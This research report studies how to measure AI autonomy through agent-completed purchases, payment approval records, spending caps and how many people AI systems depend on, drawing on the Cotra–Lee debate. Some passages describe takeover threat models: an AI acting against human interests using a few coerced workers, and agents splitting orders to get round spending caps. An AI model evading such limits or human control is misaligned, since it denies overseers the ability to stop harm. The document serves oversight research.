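| What the system does alone | Designs, mixes, incubates, measures | Drives, and decides when to ask for advice | Disconnects faults; restores supply in some networks; shuts down reactors in an emergency |
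| What people still do | Write protocols; prepare and load materials | Answer cars' questions; deal with collisions and towing | Confirm switching in some networks; repair lines; handle reactor controls |
| Who or what decides | AI, with checks by fixed code | AI, sometimes with human advice | Mostly fixed logic and operators |
| Fewest informed approvals | Probably zero per plate | Zero on an ordinary trip | Zero for automatic restoration; licensed operators control reactors |
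| What makes human steps mandatory | Physical need for loading; company practice | Company design; no federal standard | Utility settings; NRC regulations; final terms for advanced reactors missing |
| Delay from command to effect | Usually 20 hours of incubation; wait before the start missing | 150–250 milliseconds one way for remote advice; workers' decision time missing | Restoration with confirmation missing; restoration without it missing |
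| Staff on duty | Missing | About 70 for 3,000 vehicles | Missing |
| How often people step in | Missing | Missing (withheld) | Missing |
| Time to halt the whole system | Missing | Missing | Missing |
| Change over time | Software does more planning and coding; change in staff numbers missing | Missing (one reading, February 2026) | Share of networks that restore supply without confirmation missing |

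## The share of transactions that agents complete

An agent with a budget can use other people's labour and machines, even if it isn't connected to any device. It can pay a workshop to mill a part and a courier to deliver it, as the waterworks' agent does when it orders an impeller. The machinist and the driver do the work because their employers have a paid order. Money also has a wider range of uses than control of particular equipment, since it can buy almost anything that somebody sells, while a utility's switches can only route power and a cloud laboratory can only run experiments.

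An agent-completed transaction is a purchase or payment that an agent carries through to payment without a person confirming that particular transaction. The indicator is

share = agent-completed transactions / all transactions

Published figures for 2026 range from about a fifth to about a thousandth, mostly because their publishers count different things.

### What counts as an agent's purchase

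Suppose a shopper buys a kettle. If she asked a chatbot for advice and later bought the kettle on a shop's website, AI influenced the purchase. If she followed the chatbot's link to the shop, the purchase started on an AI platform. If she pressed "buy" inside the chatbot, she completed it there. And if she told an agent to find a decent kettle for under $40 and it paid while she was asleep, the agent completed the transaction without the final approval she gave in the other three cases.

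Many estimates combine purchases that agents complete with those they only initiate or influence. The consultancy Bain expects agentic commerce in the United States to reach $300 billion to $500 billion by 2030, or 15% to 25% of online sales. It counts purchases that agents "initiated, influenced, or completed" but excludes those where AI helped only with search.

The share also depends on whether transactions are counted by number or by value. Suppose a company pays 100 invoices of $5,000 each month, all approved by staff, while its agent makes 9,900 payments of one cent for data. The agent completes 99% of the company's transactions by number and 0.02% by value. Services already sell data to software in this way, so the agents' share by number could rise sharply while people still approve nearly all the money.

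Retail sales are a small part of all payments, and online sales are a small part of retail. The Census Bureau's *Quarterly Retail E-Commerce Sales* (2026) puts US online retail sales at $340.2 billion for the second quarter of 2026, or 17.1% of all retail sales. Neither total would include the impeller, because a manufacturer's sale to a waterworks is not retail. Using all payments as the denominator would include it, along with wages, rent and transfers between banks, which are so large that consumer purchases would be a tiny share of the total value.

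### From a fifth of sales to a thousandth

Salesforce, which sells software to retailers, made the broadest of these estimates. It forecast that AI and agents would influence 21% of online sales worldwide, or $75.8 billion, in Cyber Week 2026, the week that includes Black Friday. IT Masters Mag's *Cyber Week 2026* (2026) reports that the forecast extrapolates from Salesforce's and other firms' data and from market assumptions. Only 8% of the consumers Salesforce surveyed said they had ever let AI buy something for them.

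Reports can easily drop the word "influence". TechRadar's *Black Friday 2026 could be the biggest shopping week ever seen* (2026) restated the forecast as saying that agents "could account for" about a fifth of sales. A year earlier, Salesforce had credited AI and agents with $262 billion of holiday sales. RetailWire's *Did Holiday 2025 Mark a Shift Into the 'Agentic Shopping' Retail Era?* (2026) described this as a fifth of all retail sales, but it was a fifth of online sales, which came to $1.29 trillion.

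At the other extreme, Digiday's *In Graphic Detail* (2026) cites a forecast by the research firm eMarketer that agents will complete $1.44 billion of US online retail sales end to end in 2026. The forecast is $1.59 billion for 2027, $1.76 billion for 2028 and $2.17 trillion for 2030. Sales would have to grow by about 11% a year until 2028, then more than a thousandfold between 2028 and 2030.

If all four figures are in trillions, growth stays at about 11% a year throughout, and $1.44 trillion is close to the size of the whole US online retail market. eMarketer's descriptions support this reading. A note to its November forecast (EMARKETER, 2026) describes "end-to-end agentic commerce" as a scenario in which trust and standards become less of a barrier and online spending rises above a baseline. The title of an earlier chart, EMARKETER's *End-to-End Agentic Commerce Could Push US Ecommerce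 Sales to Almost $2 Trillion* (2026), refers to total sales. Lamb, in *How End-to-End Agentic Commerce Could Affect Ecommerce Sales*, estimates that full adoption would raise sales nearly 12% above the baseline by 2030. So the $1.44 billion figure is probably a misreading of total online sales in that scenario, not an estimate of what agents buy.

eMarketer does estimate sales through general-purpose AI platforms such as ChatGPT and Gemini. EMARKETER's *FAQ on retail technology* gives $20.9 billion for 2026, or 1.5% of US online retail sales. The figure includes some sales completed off the platform, for instance in a shop's own app within ChatGPT. A wider estimate, which Canaves, in *US Ecommerce 2026*, calls "AI-driven" sales, comes to 3.2%. It adds purchases made through specialist shopping assistants, and EMARKETER (2026) also counts any purchase made in a session that involved the retailer's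 own assistant. Someone who asks Amazon's assistant one question about a kettle and then buys it in the ordinary way would be included.

The two estimates agree if the wider one excludes sales through retailers' own assistants. EMARKETER's *Shoppers still buy through retailers' own AI, not ChatGPT* (2026) attributes 54.1% of AI-driven sales to these assistants. The remaining 45.9% of 3.2% is about 1.5%, the same as the estimate for AI platforms.

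The table uses the same denominator for every estimate, the sum of the Census Bureau's figures for the four quarters to June 2026, which is about $1.3 trillion. The figures for the first three quarters come from a quarterly table (Census Bureau, 2026).

| What the numerator counts | Sales in 2026 | Share of online retail sales |
|---|---|---|
| Sales that AI or agents influenced (Salesforce, Cyber Week, worldwide) | $75.8 billion | 21% |
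| AI-driven sales, including retailers' assistants (EMARKETER) | Under $50 billion | 3.2% by EMARKETER's own total |
| Sales through general-purpose AI platforms (EMARKETER) | $20.9 billion | 1.6% by the Census total |
| Sales that agents completed end to end (Digiday, probably a misreading) | $1.44 billion | 0.11% by the Census total |
| Sales that an agent paid for without a person's confirmation | No published figure | Unknown |

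Dividing by all US retail sales, about $7.7 trillion over the same period, would reduce the share for AI platforms from 1.6% to 0.27%.

The 0.11% figure is plausible even if it rests on an error. In a survey by eMarketer and Publicis Commerce, 10% of shoppers who used AI usually finished the purchase on the AI platform. If shoppers completed a tenth of the $20.9 billion in purchases that way, they would spend about $2.1 billion on AI platforms, or 0.16% of online sales. This is only a rough guess, since it applies a share of shoppers to a sum of money. Many of those shoppers presumably placed the order themselves, so the share completed by agents would be lower.

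### What sellers can see

State of AI (2026) notes that no major retailer publishes the sales that agents complete end to end. Smaller retailers may be unable to. In August 2026 PYMNTS, a news and research company that covers payments, surveyed 60 US merchants with annual revenue between $50 million and $1 billion. None of those selling through their own site or app could consistently connect visits from AI tools to completed purchases. While 51% could identify some of the visits, 37% lost track of them before the purchase, and 12% could not tell agents from people. Because the sample is small, a few per cent of such companies may still be able to connect visits to purchases, but the result rules out that ability being widespread.

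Merchants could overcount or undercount purchases by agents. A merchant who attributes every visit from a chatbot to an agent also counts people who clicked a link and made the purchase themselves. Merchants may also miss an agent that uses an ordinary browser and its owner's card, because it can look like a person. Digiday reports that Amazon has blocked Meta's shopping agent from its site. Such blocks give developers a reason to make their agents harder to recognise.

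The most widely reported figures describe visits. Adobe, whose software many retailers use to analyse their traffic, found that visits from AI services to US shops rose by 91% on Cyber Monday 2026, according to CBS News' *Cyber Monday was the biggest online shopping day of all time* (2026). These visits were 72% more likely than others to end in a purchase. However, Search Engine Journal's *Cyber Monday AI Visits Converted 72% Better Than Other Traffic* (2026) notes that Adobe did not give AI's share of visits or revenue, which may still be small. etailment's *KI-Shopping* (2026) reports that Quantum Metric, another analytics company, found a lower purchase rate for AI-referred visits in the five days before Cyber Monday, at 3.01% against 3.82% for all visits. The findings may conflict because they cover different shops and different days.

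Shopify, whose software runs many online shops, recorded 6.6 times as many orders through AI channels over the Black Friday weekend as a year earlier, according to etailment. etailment doesn't give the number of orders for either year, and a person may still have confirmed an order placed through an AI channel.

### What people say, what merchants expect and what agents have bought

Surveys of consumers' willingness to let agents buy things are much easier to find than records of agents' purchases, but they don't measure the share of transactions that agents complete. In a survey by the security company Okta, cited by Digiday, 31% of consumers said they were likely to let an agent complete a purchase without reviewing it first. The Paypers reports that 16% of consumers in a study by Riskified, a fraud-prevention company, were comfortable with an agent spending their money autonomously. In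 research by PYMNTS, 6% would let an agent make a purchase on its own. The fivefold difference suggests that the results depend heavily on the wording and the choice of respondents.

Reported behaviour comes closer to measuring this share. KTVU's *Black Friday online orders up 5% as AI, social shopping surge* reports that, after Black Friday, Salesforce estimated that about 8% of shoppers had used an agent to make a purchase for them. Salesforce's survey of more than 2,500 people in four countries gives a roughly similar figure. According to Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Salesforce* (2026), 31% had tried a personal agent, and 19% of those users had used it at the payment stage, or about 6% of everyone surveyed. But even 8% of shoppers could mean very few purchases. If each of them left one purchase in fifty to an agent, agents would make 0.16% of all purchases. Some respondents may also have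 been thinking of a chatbot purchase they had confirmed themselves.

Merchants in the PYMNTS survey expect agents to complete 13% of digital sales within two years. Those who call themselves ready for agents expect 28%, while those in the early stages of preparing expect 7%. Merchants who have spent money on preparing have a reason to hope for the higher number, and neither group seems to have had much data to use, since none of the online sellers among them can reliably trace such sales today.

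Few companies have published records of actual transactions. In December 2025, Visa announced "hundreds" of controlled, real-world purchases that agents had initiated with its partners, according to Small Business Trends' *Visa Leads Push for AI-Powered Shopping as Secure Transactions Take Off*. Visa also predicted that millions of people would use agents to complete purchases by the 2026 holiday season. The Paypers' *Mastercard and OpenAI sign agentic commerce partnership* (2026) reports that in late 2026 Mastercard's chief executive said the numbers were rising week by week but were not yet significant overall. Because Visa's prediction is about the number of people who use agents, surveys could confirm it even if card networks still handle very few agent transactions.

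Progress has not been steady either. According to Activant Capital's *Agentic Commerce* (2026), OpenAI introduced a checkout inside ChatGPT in September 2025, closed it within six months and went back to sending users to retailers' sites. Data from spring 2026 alone would have suggested a retreat, but Digiday reports that OpenAI has since launched a ChatGPT wallet that lets agents buy through retailers' own checkouts.

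### How a payment can record that a person was present

Payment systems could replace much of this guesswork, because they handle the purchase at the moment when somebody either approves it or doesn't. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) uses digitally signed records called "mandates". In the version Google published in September 2025, a buyer who is present signs a cart mandate, which lists the exact items and the price. A buyer who will be absent signs an intent mandate in advance, with conditions such as a price limit and an expiry date, and the agent buys when it finds something that meets them. A separate payment mandate shows the card network and the buyer's bank that an agent took part and whether the buyer was present.

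A monitoring body could divide the number of payments marked "buyer not present" by the total number of payments. That would be far better than a survey, but it would cover only purchases made through the protocol. The mark also doesn't show whether the buyer gave informed approval. A buyer who signs a cart without reading it still counts as present. An absent buyer's payment gets the same mark whether the standing authorisation is very broad or narrow, as with Amazon's "Auto Buy" feature, which purchases an item once it falls to a target price.

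Visa and Mastercard are building agent payments on tokens, numbers that stand in for a card number. Mastercard's Agent Pay uses them to confirm that the buyer has authorised the agent. Both the merchant and the bank that issued the card know that an agent is buying, which would make it possible to count agents' purchases. But the buyer may have approved the specific order or only given the agent permission months earlier, so counting the transactions that agents complete requires a second record that shows which. Mastercard's Verifiable Intent, which records what the buyer intended, might provide it.

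Coverage is still poor. On 18 November 2026, Visa (2026) described partners who were still testing agent tokens in authorisation and processing. Some agents pay with one-time virtual card numbers, which Mastercard doesn't support as a solution. In the Salesforce survey, 36% of people who use personal agents had given theirs a separate credit card. Unless those cards use agent tokens, the network may record the agents' purchases as ordinary card payments.

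### What a spending cap does

Digiday reports that Walmart lets customers cap an agent's spending at $50, $100 or $200. If purchases above the cap need the customer's approval, the cap separates purchases that a person approves from those that no one does.

A hypothetical household makes 100 purchases: 60 averaging $25, 25 averaging $75, 10 averaging $150 and 5 averaging $600. An agent handles all of them, and the cap applies to each order separately.

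| Cap per order | Purchases without approval, by number | By value |
|---|---|---|
| $50 | 60% | 19% |
| $100 | 85% | 43% |
| $200 | 95% | 62% |

Raising the cap from $50 to $200 increases the agent-completed share from 60% to 95% by number, although the agent is no more capable. The share can therefore rise because one large retailer changed a single default setting.

An agent can also get around a cap on each order by splitting a purchase. If the cap is $200, it can buy $800 worth of goods in five orders of $160. A second cap on the monthly total would limit this. If that cap is $1,000, the agent can make five purchases of $200 or a hundred of $10 before anyone has to approve anything. The total cap limits how much money the buyer can lose, but it doesn't limit physical damage, because a cheap item can do far more damage than an expensive television.

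Rules about what the agent may buy and from whom would limit physical effects more directly. EMARKETER's *Agentic commerce Trends & Statistics* (2026) describes a Mastercard product, AgentCard, that has merchant rules as well as purchase limits. Sellers can set restrictions too. About six in ten merchants in the PYMNTS survey would not let agents buy high-value items, and roughly half would hold back custom products, which would include the waterworks' impeller. Fewer than one in six had defined what agents may buy.

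Visa tested how often agents buy the wrong thing. The Paypers' *Visa launches benchmark for AI shopping agents* reports that 22 models attempted 15 shopping tasks three times each and passed 57.2% of the attempts. In 54% of the failures, or about 23% of all attempts, the model bought something anyway, either an unsuitable product or one chosen before learning all the customer's requirements. Visa designed the tasks to be difficult and has yet to extend the test to payment, so the rate for everyday purchases is probably lower. A spending cap would not prevent these mistakes if the price was below the cap.

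### How long a payment can be reversed

Settlement is the step in which money changes hands, and it is final when the payer can no longer undo it. A cardholder can dispute a purchase for weeks or months, under rules set by the card network. An instant bank transfer is usually final within seconds, and the payer's bank can then only ask for the money back. A blockchain transfer has no bank to reverse it, although the company that issues a digital dollar may be able to freeze the coins.

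Staff may have much more or less time to recover the money than to prevent the physical effect. If the waterworks' agent buys the wrong impeller by card, staff may be able to dispute the payment a month later, after the impeller has been running for weeks. If the agent pays by instant transfer, the money is gone at once, but staff can still call the supplier or tell the fitter not to install the part.

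Faster settlement can indirectly shorten the response window. Suppose a supplier starts work only after payment arrives. If an ordinary transfer takes two days, the buyer has two days to cancel before work begins. With an instant transfer, the supplier can start the same afternoon, so people lose those two days even though nobody has removed an approval or sped up a machine.

Better records may also make disputes harder for buyers to win. Card rules protect buyers well against payments they never authorised, but an agent's unwanted purchase may fall within the limits of a mandate the buyer signed, and the seller can then produce the signature as evidence. The buyer might still complain that the goods were faulty, but could hardly complain that the agent chose badly within its instructions.

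### Payments that nobody touches

Banks tracked how often transactions went through without human help long before language models could make purchases. Their "straight-through processing" rate is the share of payments that go from instruction to settlement without anyone retyping, correcting or releasing them. If 9,700 of 10,000 payments need no such help, the rate is 97%.

Transactions can go straight through without AI. A bank can pay a tenant's rent every month under a standing order, and a stock system can reorder 20 filters whenever fewer than ten are left. Many steps in securities trading were automated in the same way. The straight-through rate also covers only the steps after the system receives an instruction, so it doesn't show whether a person decided to pay. If the waterworks' finance director lets the agent buy parts without a signature, the purchase needs one less approval,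 but the bank's straight-through rate stays the same.

| Transaction | Straight-through | Agent-completed | AI-influenced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing order pays the rent | Yes | No | No |
| Shopper takes a chatbot's advice, then pays on the shop's site | Usually | No | Yes |
| Agent buys a filter within its spending limit | Usually | Yes | Yes |
| Agent buys a filter, and a bank clerk corrects the account number | No | Yes | Yes |

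To show a change caused by AI, a record has to include whether a person, a fixed rule or an agent started each payment, and whether anyone confirmed it. If it leaves out who or what started the payment, a company that replaces its reordering rule with an agent appears unchanged, even though the agent may be able to choose a new product or supplier and the rule could not. A company that connects an agent but keeps every approval appears to have given up control if the confirmations aren't recorded.

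### Why a small share can hide a large change

If agents make ten million purchases and all but ten are groceries, the indicator almost entirely reflects grocery purchases. The other ten might be experiments at a cloud laboratory or control equipment for a power network, but adding or removing an approval for them would change the share by at most one part in a million.

Growth in the share will probably come from the least consequential purchases. In eMarketer's scenario of end-to-end agentic commerce, the largest gains are in food, drink and household supplies, which people buy often and with little thought. If agents took over half of all detergent orders, the share would jump without any dangerous purchase becoming easier. The share could also stay below 1% even if every supplier of custom machine parts began to quote automatically and accept orders from agents.

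A monitoring body would learn more from a list of goods and services chosen for how consequential their use could be. For each item, testers could check how many suppliers would sell it to an agent without informed human approval on either side, how large an order they would accept, and how soon they would deliver it. A few test purchases could show this even where no supplier can identify agents in its sales data. The results would be out of date within months, and publishing the names of the most permissive suppliers would help people who want to cause harm.

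The share can also rise because of payments that buy nothing. Developers test their systems by sending small payments, sometimes thousands of times a night. Visa's hundreds of purchases in 2025 were also controlled pilots, so they are weak evidence of ordinary demand. A company could also make its payment system look more popular with wash payments, which move money between accounts that one owner controls. If two agents pass the same dollar between them 100,000 times, they produce 100,000 transactions and $100,000 of volume. This costs very little where the fee for each transaction is a fraction of a cent.

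Card fees make a count of card purchases more expensive to inflate than a count of payments between software wallets. Analysts can remove payments between accounts with the same owner, subtract refunds, and count separate buyers and sellers as well as transactions. Someone who controls enough accounts can defeat each of these corrections for a while. Proof that a seller delivered something to an unrelated buyer would be much harder to fake, and a courier's delivery record could supply it for physical goods.

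## How many people AI systems still depend on

An agent that buys an impeller needs a driver and a fitter for that one order, but the computers it runs on constantly need far more people, including power-station crews, chip-plant technicians, miners and electricians. In a 2026 debate with the journalist Timothy B. Lee, *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra of METR, an organisation that tests AI models, proposed counting them. This would mean mapping the whole chain that keeps AI running, from mines to data centres, working out how many people it could not do without, and tracking how that number shrinks. Cotra guesses that the number today is in the tens of millions, and Lee agrees, but nobody has mapped the chain.

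The number of people AI systems depend on would reach zero with what Cotra calls self-sufficient AI. In January 2026 Cotra defined this as a set of AI systems, together with the chips, power plants, factories and robots behind them, that could go on making copies of itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. It would have to repair what breaks, mine quartz, turn it into chips and build new sources of power. An AI system that could run repair robots wouldn't meet the definition if people still did all the maintenance at power plants, because without those people it might shut down for lack of robots.

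Cotra watches the number before it reaches zero because AI systems might not need everyone's consent. An AI system acting against human interests would depend on much of the world economy carrying on as usual if it needed tens of millions of people, but a few coerced or willing people would be enough if it needed only thousands or hundreds. She also thinks AI systems could plausibly take control while they still depend on people for physical work, so a high count doesn't rule out a takeover.

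### Who counts as necessary

The count applies the sleeping test to an industry instead of a single order, which raises two difficulties.

A count of the people AI systems depend on needs to specify a period, such as a month or ten years. If all power-station workers stopped work, many data centres would probably lose power within days, but if all chip-plant workers stopped, the chips already installed could run for years, and AI systems would lose only replacements and growth. The count also needs a fixed amount of AI to sustain, because otherwise a boom in data centres could raise the number of people even as each data centre needed fewer.

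People can also replace one another. Suppose a power station has 100 trained operators and needs any 60 of them to keep it running. Then 41 can stop it by refusing to work. If automation cuts the need to five while all 100 stay available, an AI system has to win over only five people, and stopping the station would take 96 refusals. A record should give both the number of people needed and the number who would have to refuse, because needing fewer people makes coercion easier and can make it harder to stop the system by refusing.

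In a later post in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra measures dependence by the output an industry would lose if all its people were removed. In every major sector, she writes, the loss has always been 100%. At what she calls "adequacy", machines can just barely produce something without people. At "parity", removing the AI systems would hurt output more than removing the people, and at "supremacy", output would rise without people. The loss could stay at 100% while the number of necessary people fell from ten million to a thousand, so this measure can't replace the count of necessary people.

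### Why Lee expects people to remain necessary

Lee starts with repair. A human body works for decades in a wide range of situations, while a prototype robot might run for an hour or two on a battery and need fixing after a few days. If an elbow motor wears out every week, the robot may cost more than the worker it replaces. Repair also directly affects how many people are needed. If a million robots each break down once a week and each repair takes a technician an hour, the repairs require 25,000 technicians working 40 hours a week. If the robots break down once a year, about 480 technicians are enough.

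He also doubts that AI systems would have the knowledge they need. If everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared but left the machines and textbooks behind, he thinks the rest of humanity might take decades to restart the plants, because thousands of people know things about particular machines that nobody has written down.

Lee expects companies to buy specialised robots that do 95% to 99% of a task, and to hire people for the rest, such as carrying parts to the robot, unloading the driverless lorry or mending what breaks. This work is spread across many places. A mine in Chile needs somebody in Chile, and other people have to climb telephone poles or connect fibres in crawl spaces.

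The number of people still needed depends partly on how scattered the remaining work is. Suppose, using invented figures, that 20 million people are necessary today and robots take over 99% of each job. The remaining work would fill 200,000 full-time posts. But if it is spread over 500,000 sites that each need one person on hand day and night, covering the 168-hour week takes 4.2 people per site at 40 hours each, or 2.1 million in all. Automating 99% of the work would then reduce the number of people needed by only about 90%.

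Cotra replies that companies will train AI systems on unwritten knowledge wherever that is profitable, as it would be in chip plants, and that more capable systems could learn unfamiliar tasks by reading and experimenting. She expects general-purpose robots to handle the scattered tasks that remain, much as language models learned coding and essay writing together. She thinks control software limits robots more than their bodies do. Lee sees the bodies as a bigger obstacle, especially the hands, which need to sense and apply exactly the right force.

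| | Cotra | Lee |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast for self-sufficient AI | More likely than not within 10 years | Under 10% within 20 years; median 50 years; 10–20% chance of never |
| People needed once robots do most physical work | Plausibly thousands | Far more, perhaps millions or tens of millions |
| What to watch | Quality of robot hands; humanoid output; general-purpose robot control; automation of chip and power production by any kind of robot | Number, ability, cost and repairability of humanoid robots |

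If specialised machines took over most tasks while few companies bought humanoids, Cotra would see progress towards self-sufficiency, while Lee would see a sign that people still had an essential role. Lee treats humanoids as the early warning because only a robot that can go where people go could take over the remaining tasks.

Their robot indicators could also miss a route that Cotra takes seriously, in which very capable AI systems direct laboratory research and develop tiny self-replicating machines. Robot shipments and factory automation would then give little warning.

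### Humanoid robot output

Companies shipped more than 38,000 humanoid robots in the first nine months of 2026, including over 16,000 in the third quarter, according to Counterpoint Research figures in Vedomosti's *Мировые поставки гуманоидных роботов превысили 38 000 экземпляров* (2026). Counterpoint's *Global humanoid robot shipments soar nearly 300 percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026) reports more than 22,000 shipments in the first half of the year and forecasts over 50,000 for the whole year.

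Other firms give different counts of humanoid robots shipped. For 2025, TechNode's *China's AgiBot leads global humanoid robot shipments in 2025, Omdia says* (2026) gives about 13,000, while CGTN (2026) cites the research firm IDC's count of about 18,000. Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a humanoid. El Diario Web's *Se triplicaron los envíos de robots humanoides en un año* (2026) reports that Unitree, a Chinese manufacturer, objects to its rival AgiBot including robots on wheels. In estimating how many people AI still depends on, a robot's work matters more than whether it has legs. A wheeled robot that loads a machine may replace someone in the chain that sustains AI, while a walking robot that dances at a trade fair does not.

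By that test, the figures are much smaller. El Diario Web reports that manufacturing made up 12.8% of shipments in Counterpoint's count for the first half of 2026 and logistics 4.9%, or about 3,900 robots together. Entertainment made up 33.6%, and research and the production of training data 27%. Yet TechNode's *Chinese makers accounted for more than 97% of global humanoid robot shipments* (2026) reports 19,100 shipments for the same six months and classes over 70% of them, more than 13,000, as industrial or commercial. The categories probably differ, since a robot that greets visitors at a theme park could count as commercial or as entertainment.

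Growth in humanoid robot shipments in the third quarter of 2026 came mainly from parks, shops and other public places. Factory and warehouse projects were still at the proof-of-concept stage, according to IT Home's *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台，服务场景成核心增长驱动力* (2026), and Counterpoint expects clearer growth there in the first half of 2027.

Robot production is rising fast enough to count as evidence for Cotra, and Lee said that a rapid takeoff in numbers would suggest he was wrong, even if the robots weren't very good. But Lee's case depends on how long the robots last and what they cost to repair, and shipments don't show either. The robots that collect training data do no useful work today, but they may matter most if Cotra is right about control software.

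### Automation of chip plants

Modern chip plants still rely on people for maintenance and some material handling. Overhead transport systems deliver silicon wafers to the front of the machines without human help, but maintenance behind the machines has had little or no automation, according to SEMICON Taiwan's *Transforming semiconductor manufacturing & sustainability by automating preventative maintenance using robotics*. This source summarizes a talk on work by Lam Research, which sells maintenance robots, but independent reports agree that much manual work remains. Tom's Hardware's *Samsung, SK hynix, and Micron form unlikely alliance to standardize robot charging* reports that modern plants still need people to unpack products and move materials between floors, and that workers in older plants push wafers around on carts.

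A 2026 white paper on maintenance from the industry association SEMI found that more than 97% of component logistics were not designed for robots to handle, Shim reports in *SEMI Releases White Paper on PM Automation*. In a survey behind the paper, 79 people from companies including Intel, Samsung and SK hynix expected automated maintenance to take 8.23 years on average, and about half said ten, according to Asia Business Daily's *반도체 업계 "자동화 8년 걸린다…공정 로봇 도입, PM 표준화부터 이뤄져야*. The survey ran in summer 2025, which puts the average estimate at late 2033. The main obstacle, which 87.3% named, is equipment not designed for automation, according to SEMICON Korea's *Advancing Autonomous Fabs*.

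Samsung and SK hynix nevertheless plan autonomous chip plants by 2030. These plans don't necessarily conflict with the survey, because a plant could schedule and run production by itself while contractors still replaced worn parts. SK hynix says software has already cut the time for tasks such as equipment maintenance and defect analysis by more than half, according to Asia Business Daily's *SK Hynix to Build 'Autonomous Fab' by 2030* (2026). Halving the time could halve the number of engineers or let the same engineers look after twice as many machines, but the plant would still need engineers either way.

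Samsung set up a permanent team in September 2026 to develop robots for chip plants. Maintenance will probably be its first target, but the team is still defining routes and collecting data, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Samsung forms team dedicated to developing robots for chip plants*. Tom's Hardware reports in *STMicro to deploy humanoid robots to its legacy fabs in Europe* that STMicroelectronics expects to deploy more than 100 humanoids at older plants over the next few years to carry wafers and load machines. Newer plants already use fixed equipment for this work.

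A labour dispute gave a rough test of how much chip plants still need people. On the night of 23 April 2026, many Samsung workers skipped a shift after a rally over pay. Production fell by 58% in the foundry business, which makes chips to other companies' designs, and by 18% in memory chips, according to union figures in Jin (2026), *Samsung's chip output drops overnight as workers protest over pay, union says*. Samsung declined to comment. The figures measure wafer movement during the shift, not finished chips (TrendForce, 2026, *Samsung’s May Strike Seen Disrupting Up to 4% of DRAM Output*). The memory business may have lost less because it is more automated or because fewer of its workers skipped the shift.

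One night is also too short to show the full dependence. An engineer cited by TrendForce warned that with fewer staff, machines would gradually go out of service and disrupt the rest of the line. The union planned an 18-day strike, and Samsung believed the absence of nearly 45,000 members could cause a full shutdown, according to Fortune (2026).

In the dispute, Samsung applied for a court order, saying it needed at least 7,000 workers during a strike to protect life and safety. The union argued that weekend staffing, a smaller number, would be enough (Financial News, 2026). Both sides knew the plants, but each had a reason to argue for its own figure. Neither figure is an estimate of how many people Samsung needs for normal chip production. Counting the people needed across the whole AI supply chain would involve thousands of such disputes, mostly without a court to settle them.

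### Necessary people who only follow instructions

A count of approvals could miss the people Cotra wants to count, because they may neither judge orders nor refuse them. She and Lee discuss a case in which workers wear head-mounted cameras and an AI system tells them what to do through earpieces. The workers need no special skill because the system has it. Lee thinks this would be possible in theory a decade or more before robots could do everything people do, though he hopes people wouldn't put up with it.

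In that society, millions of people might be necessary, but all their work would consist of labour steps, with no informed approvals. For example, a worker told to replace the grey cable in the third cabinet can't tell whether it feeds a hospital's computers or a system that is attacking a hospital.

The people an AI system depends on could still stop working, but to restrain the system they would have to know what it was doing and act together. The Samsung union shows the difference organisation makes. Its membership grew from about 6,300 in September 2025 to over 76,000 in April 2026, according to JURIST's *Samsung Electronics reaches last-minute wage deal with labor union* (2026). Samsung presumably needed about as many people throughout, but the union could threaten to shut the company's plants only after it had grown. Samsung averted the strike with a deal that made more than 60% of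 its workforce eligible for bonuses of about $370,000 (Sobhan, 2026, *Samsung avoids strike as workers approve massive bonus deal*).

Workers with earpieces would have less power. They might talk to one another mainly through the system that directs them, and anyone willing to wear an earpiece could replace them. Samsung's technicians are hard to replace because of the unwritten knowledge that Lee describes. If AI systems acquire that knowledge, workers could lose much of their leverage before any robots arrive, even if the number of workers stays the same.

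Employers may also automate in response to labor disputes. Wccftech's *Samsung Bets On Unmanned Fabs By 2030 To Break Its Union’s Leverage* interprets the company's plans that way. But Samsung showed its plans for humanoid robots in chip plants in March, before the April walkout, so the dispute can't be the only reason.

Even well-informed and organised workers can take longer to act than a bad order takes to carry out. The Samsung union announced its strike four weeks ahead, and a chip-plant strike leaves existing AI systems running. Withholding work could obstruct a plan that takes months, such as building up a large stock of machines, but not a command that takes effect within the hour.

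### In what order robots might replace physical labour

*The Industrial Explosion* (2025), which the research organisation Forethought calls a rough research note, describes a possible sequence. An "industrial explosion" is growth that reinforces itself because robot factories build more robot factories.

At first, AI systems direct human workers and improve how whole firms operate. Forethought estimates that better individual work could double physical output, better organisation could triple it, and moving office workers into manual jobs could double it again, raising it about tenfold in total. The number of people doing necessary physical work could therefore rise at this stage, even as their influence over decisions falls. Someone who tracked only that number would conclude that AI was becoming more dependent on humans.

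Robots and other machines then take over the work until factories can collectively reproduce themselves without human labour. The number of people AI systems depend on would fall mainly in this period. In the last stage, very small machines do the building because they can replicate faster. Forethought suggests that physical labour might eventually double in days or weeks.

The main uncertainty is how long robots would take to double their number at the start. Forethought's main text suggests about a year, while its appendix ends with "a few years". One estimate is based on US manufacturing, which produces $2.6 of output a year for every $5.4 of equipment. At that rate the equipment could reproduce itself in about two years, and better management by AI might make this two to four times faster. Another estimate assumes a $100,000 robot that does $240,000 worth of work a year, so it pays for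 itself in five months. Forethought lengthens this to one or two years because new factories are expensive, especially if built in a hurry, and then shortens it again because AI would lower labour costs.

The two sides of the debate differ roughly over whether the number of robots will double every year or every three years. Counterpoint expects total humanoid installations to pass 100,000 by 2027, according to Robotics and Automation News (2026). Lee speaks of needing 100 million to a billion robots. Growing from 100,000 to 100 million takes about ten doublings, or ten years if the number doubles every year and thirty if it doubles every three. The number of robots of all kinds worldwide took six years to double most recently.

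Today's faster growth in humanoids can't be compared directly with Forethought's estimate, because people build today's humanoids and the estimate assumes AI systems that can already control robots as well as people control their bodies. The estimated doubling time would also shrink as production became cheaper, perhaps halving after every one to five doublings. But factories need more than robots, and any other machine or piece of infrastructure that stayed slow and expensive to build could hold back the rest.

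## Deciding when long response windows can no longer be assumed

The claim that people will always have time to stop a bad order is false if they would be too late in even one channel. A monitoring body therefore needs to judge each channel separately, by a rule fixed in advance.

### The rule

For each channel, the body names a harmful physical effect ("the hospital has no water") and records:

- the fewest informed approvals on any route to that effect, and the share of bad orders they catch in tests
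- the shortest time from order to effect, and the response window within it
- how many such effects the channel can complete in a day
- the stopping time in slow drills, not the average one
- the harm the channel could do before people halted it

The body should stop assuming a long response window for a channel when all of the following are true of a single route:

1. Serious harm is possible before people could halt it.
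2. The route has no effective informed approval.
3. The margin is negative.

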